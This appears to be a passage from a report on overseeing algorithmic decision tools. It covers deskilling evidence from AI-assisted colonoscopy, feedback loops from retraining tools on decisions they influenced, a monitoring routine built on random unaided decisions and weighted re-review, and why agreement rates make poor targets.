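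The UK regulator's *Guidance on AI and data protection* says a reviewer should weigh the recommendation against all the available information and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject it. If reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated. Staff with a target like naviHealth's 1% would find that hard to show. The regulator has been revising its guidance to fit the 2025 Act, so institutions should check for the latest version.

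### Green's objection

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that gave people a role in overseeing government algorithms. Some restricted solely automated decisions, others stressed the official's discretion, and others demanded "meaningful" human input. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, because they are poor at judging an algorithm's quality and at deciding when to override it. In his view, the policies also make poor tools look acceptable, because an agency can justify buying one by pointing to the caseworker who may override it, then blame her when it goes wrong.

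Green would require the agency to justify the tool before adopting it and to provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public, or bodies accountable to it, would then review that case and decide whether to approve it.

Much of the evidence supports him. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool, and radiologists with years of training misused a prediction that came with instructions and 50 examples.

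But these results mostly concern how well people improve on a working tool, and Allegheny County's call workers did notice when their tool was broken. A right to human review also keeps someone accountable to the person affected, as in the New Jersey bail appeals. Removing the human role would end that accountability and leave the poor tool in place.

Green does not propose to remove human oversight, so the practical disagreement is about who has to prove what, and when. His objection is strongest when an agency answers doubts about a tool's accuracy by saying that staff will catch its errors, since the agency could first test that claim by planting errors or hiding some of the recommendations. But his rule would be hard to satisfy if it required proof that decisions improve. Dane County ran a randomised trial for two and a half years, and even the full data would probably have failed to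 detect a realistic improvement. A court with a useful tool might have to wait many years for permission to use it, and would need to weigh that delay against the risk of adopting a bad one.

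## Checking the arrangement after it is in use

A trial measures how a tool affected certain professionals and cases during one period. Afterwards, professionals may trust the tool more, or lose interest in it, as Virginia's judges seem to have done with their scores. Cases also change, for example when a recession sends an employment office many people who would normally have found work by themselves.

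The institution may also update the tool. Retraining can change many people's scores while barely changing overall accuracy, as the two models in the admissions experiment showed. Professionals who had learned when to distrust the old version would have to learn this again for the new one.

### Whether professionals lose their unaided skill

A professional who relies on a tool may get worse at doing the task without it. This matters if the tool breaks down or if the institution expects her to notice its mistakes. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. Image-recognition systems help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

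Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then had it on some days and off on others. They compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) or a cancer fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

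On days with the tool, the rate was 25.3%. A trial that began after the tool was introduced would have compared this with the 22.4% on days without it and shown a gain of about 3 points from the tool, although both rates were below the original 28.4%. Differences of 3 points could easily be chance in a study of this size, but the example shows why an institution should measure unaided performance before introducing a tool.

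The tool may not have caused the fall in the detection rate. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that people with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases.

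The rate also fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. By these figures, the five women accounted for about two-thirds of the lost detections, so the fall looks less like a general effect of AI. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study it responds to, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply be moving their attention to other parts of the examination. They advise hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule regular practice with it switched off. In a published reply, the Polish researchers called their study hypothesis-generating.

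Two other studies found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
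| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. The odds ratio for the experienced doctors was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval is compatible with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so detection might fall while doctors use AI and recover after they stop. AI didn't improve the experienced Norwegians' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced Norwegians gained many months of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a decline.

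*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers 4,712 colonoscopies at a Japanese centre where half of the rooms had AI. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline over three years. The research team included developers of the AI system, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study.

The evidence that AI causes a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak, even in colonoscopy, and we can infer little from these studies about judges or caseworkers. The worry is still plausible. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that people learn from checking an assistant's answers, so they may learn less from an assistant that is always right because they stop checking. The way a tool gives advice may also affect people's skill. In an experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people's own first predictions improved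 when the system was selective about when to advise them.

### When a tool learns from decisions it influenced

Once professionals follow a tool's recommendations, their decisions are no longer independent evidence of whether the tool was right. If the institution retrains the tool on those decisions, it can make the tool's mistakes permanent.

Suppose a new law entitles 100 seasonal workers a year to a benefit, but the tool, trained on older decisions, recommends refusing all of them. Caseworkers would approve 80 on their own, but they approve 40 when they see the recommendation. At the end of the year, the office retrains the tool to recommend whichever decision was more common for each type of applicant. Since caseworkers refused 60 of the 100, the new version also recommends refusal. Caseworkers trust the updated tool more, and in the second year they approve only 20.

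| | Applicants approved | Recommendations that match the decision | Recommendations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation hidden | 80 | 20% | 0% |
| First year | 40 | 60% | 0% |
| Second year | 20 | 80% | 0% |

The tool looks four times as accurate against the office's records as it would have against independent decisions, but it is wrong about every one of these applicants. If the office had hidden the recommendation from caseworkers in a random fifth of cases, they would have approved about 16 of those 20 applicants. Retraining the tool on only those decisions would have corrected the mistake.

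Training a tool on outcomes instead of decisions helps, but selective labels remain a problem, because the decisions affect which outcomes are observed. If judges jail the defendants whom a bail tool wrongly rates as dangerous, the court never sees how those defendants would have behaved on release, so it lacks the data to correct the tool. In child protection, a high score may lead to an investigation that ends in a child's removal, and the removal then counts as a correct prediction.

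### Why a professional may never learn whether the tool is better

Professionals don't necessarily learn from experience how good a tool is. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a professional, such as a doctor deciding on biopsies, who supervises a machine that may be better or worse than she is. She finds out whether the machine was right only when she does the biopsy, so she revises her opinion of it only in those cases.

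Suppose a better machine would flag 90% of patients who need a biopsy and 10% of those who don't, while a worse one would flag 75% and 20%. Each correct flag then raises the odds that the machine is the better kind by a factor of 1.2 (0.90/0.75), and each false alarm halves them (0.10/0.20).

Suppose the machine is the better kind, the doctor follows it, and 10 of 100 patients need a biopsy. The machine flags 9 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. After 9 correct flags and 9 false alarms, her odds that it is the better kind have fallen to about 1% of what they were (1.2⁹ × 0.5⁹). These odds don't count the 81 patients the machine correctly left unflagged, because nobody checked them. If she had checked all 100, the odds would have risen about 56-fold.

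When her trust falls far enough, she relies on her own judgment again. She then biopsies some patients the machine had not flagged, and often finds that it was right about them. Her trust recovers, she follows the machine again, and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that her belief never settles if the share of cases that need action is low enough, below about 30% in this example.

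A doctor may also make the opposite mistake and permanently trust a machine that is worse than she is. This can happen when most patients need a biopsy, because most of the machine's flags are then correct and a doctor who follows it never finds out about the patients it missed. The outcome depends partly on luck, since a few early false alarms could make her rely on her own judgment long enough to discover that the machine is worse.

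These results come from a model, and a doctor who remembered that she had checked only some cases would do better. Still, based on the model, a possible remedy is to check some of the cases in which nobody acted. Hospitals can do that with a second test or later follow-up, though courts can't do it for people in jail.

### A monitoring routine

An institution should collect a sample of unaided decisions before it turns the tool on. After that, in a random share of cases, perhaps 10%, it can ask professionals to record a decision before they see the tool's output. They may then look at the output and change their minds, so nobody has to go without the tool's help. Software should pick the cases, because staff might skip the difficult ones.

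The first decisions show how often professionals would agree with the tool anyway and whether their unaided skill is changing. They also provide records for retraining that the current recommendation has not influenced. Keeping the random share permanently would let the institution continue testing, unlike Dane County after its trial.

For every case, the institution should log the recommendation, the score, the version of the tool, the final decision and whether the professional had seen the output. It should ask professionals to explain every override and a random sample of agreements.

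A second professional then re-reviews some of the cases blind, with more time or evidence than the first had. The sample has to include both agreements and overrides. Suppose an office decides 1,000 cases a month, with 900 agreements and 100 overrides, and re-reviews 50 of each. Reviewers find 5 errors among the agreements (10%) and 15 among the overrides (30%). Because the office reviewed a much larger share of the overrides, each reviewed agreement represents 18 cases and each reviewed override represents 2. The estimate is therefore 5 × 18 + 15 × 2 = 120 errors, or 12% of all cases, compared with 20% of the reviewed cases. An estimated 90 of the 120 errors are among the agreements, and the office would have missed them if it had reviewed only overrides.

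*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that, in general, when scores determine which cases get an audit, simple estimates can remain wrong no matter how many audits are done. Weighting each case by its chance of selection, as in the example, corrects this, but only if every kind of case has some chance of selection, including cases where the tool is very confident.

Large institutions can review a smaller share of their cases. The method in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) always audits some cases at random, and the share audited this way is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of cases. An office with eight times as many cases would randomly audit half as large a share, or four times as many cases.

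Monthly results will still be noisy. With 50 reviews of each kind, the true error rate in the example could be between about 4% and 20%. A year of reviews would narrow that to roughly 10–14%, so managers should usually wait for several months of data before reacting to a change.

### Warning signs

The institution should report quality and agreement as separate figures, because the meaning of a change in one can depend on the other. Suppose agreement rises from 76% to 90% over a year while errors found on re-review rise from 12% to 16%. A report on agreement alone would make this look like a success. Harder cases could explain the extra errors, but if professionals' first decisions in the random share are as accurate as before, the likelier explanation is that they are following wrong recommendations.

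| Warning sign | Possible reasons | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and errors both rise | Staff follow wrong recommendations | Plant a few errors, as in the test for automation bias |
| First decisions become less accurate | Staff are losing skill, or cases are harder | Give staff some old files from before the tool arrived |
| First decisions match the tool more often | Staff have adopted its habits, or retraining has copied theirs | Run the original version on the new cases |
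| Agreement jumps after an update | The new version gives different recommendations | Run both versions on the same cases |
| Overrides cluster in one type of case | The law or the caseload has changed, or staff treat that group differently | Re-review more cases of that type |

A fall in agreement isn't necessarily a bad sign. In the seasonal-worker example, more overrides would have meant fewer wrongful refusals.

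### Why agreement should not be a target

Suppose a tool recommends one of two possible decisions in each case and is right 80% of the time. A professional who never made a mistake would agree with it in 80% of cases, so she would miss a 90% agreement target. To meet the target, she would have to make at least 10 wrong decisions in every 100. A colleague who accepted every recommendation without opening the file would meet it.

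A target also makes the agreement rate useless for monitoring, because managers can no longer tell whether staff agree with the tool or are protecting their jobs, as at naviHealth. A minimum number of overrides would be no better, since staff could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

If managers want a target, they should base it on errors found on re-review and apply it to teams rather than individuals, because one person's reviewed cases will usually be too few to distinguish skill from luck.
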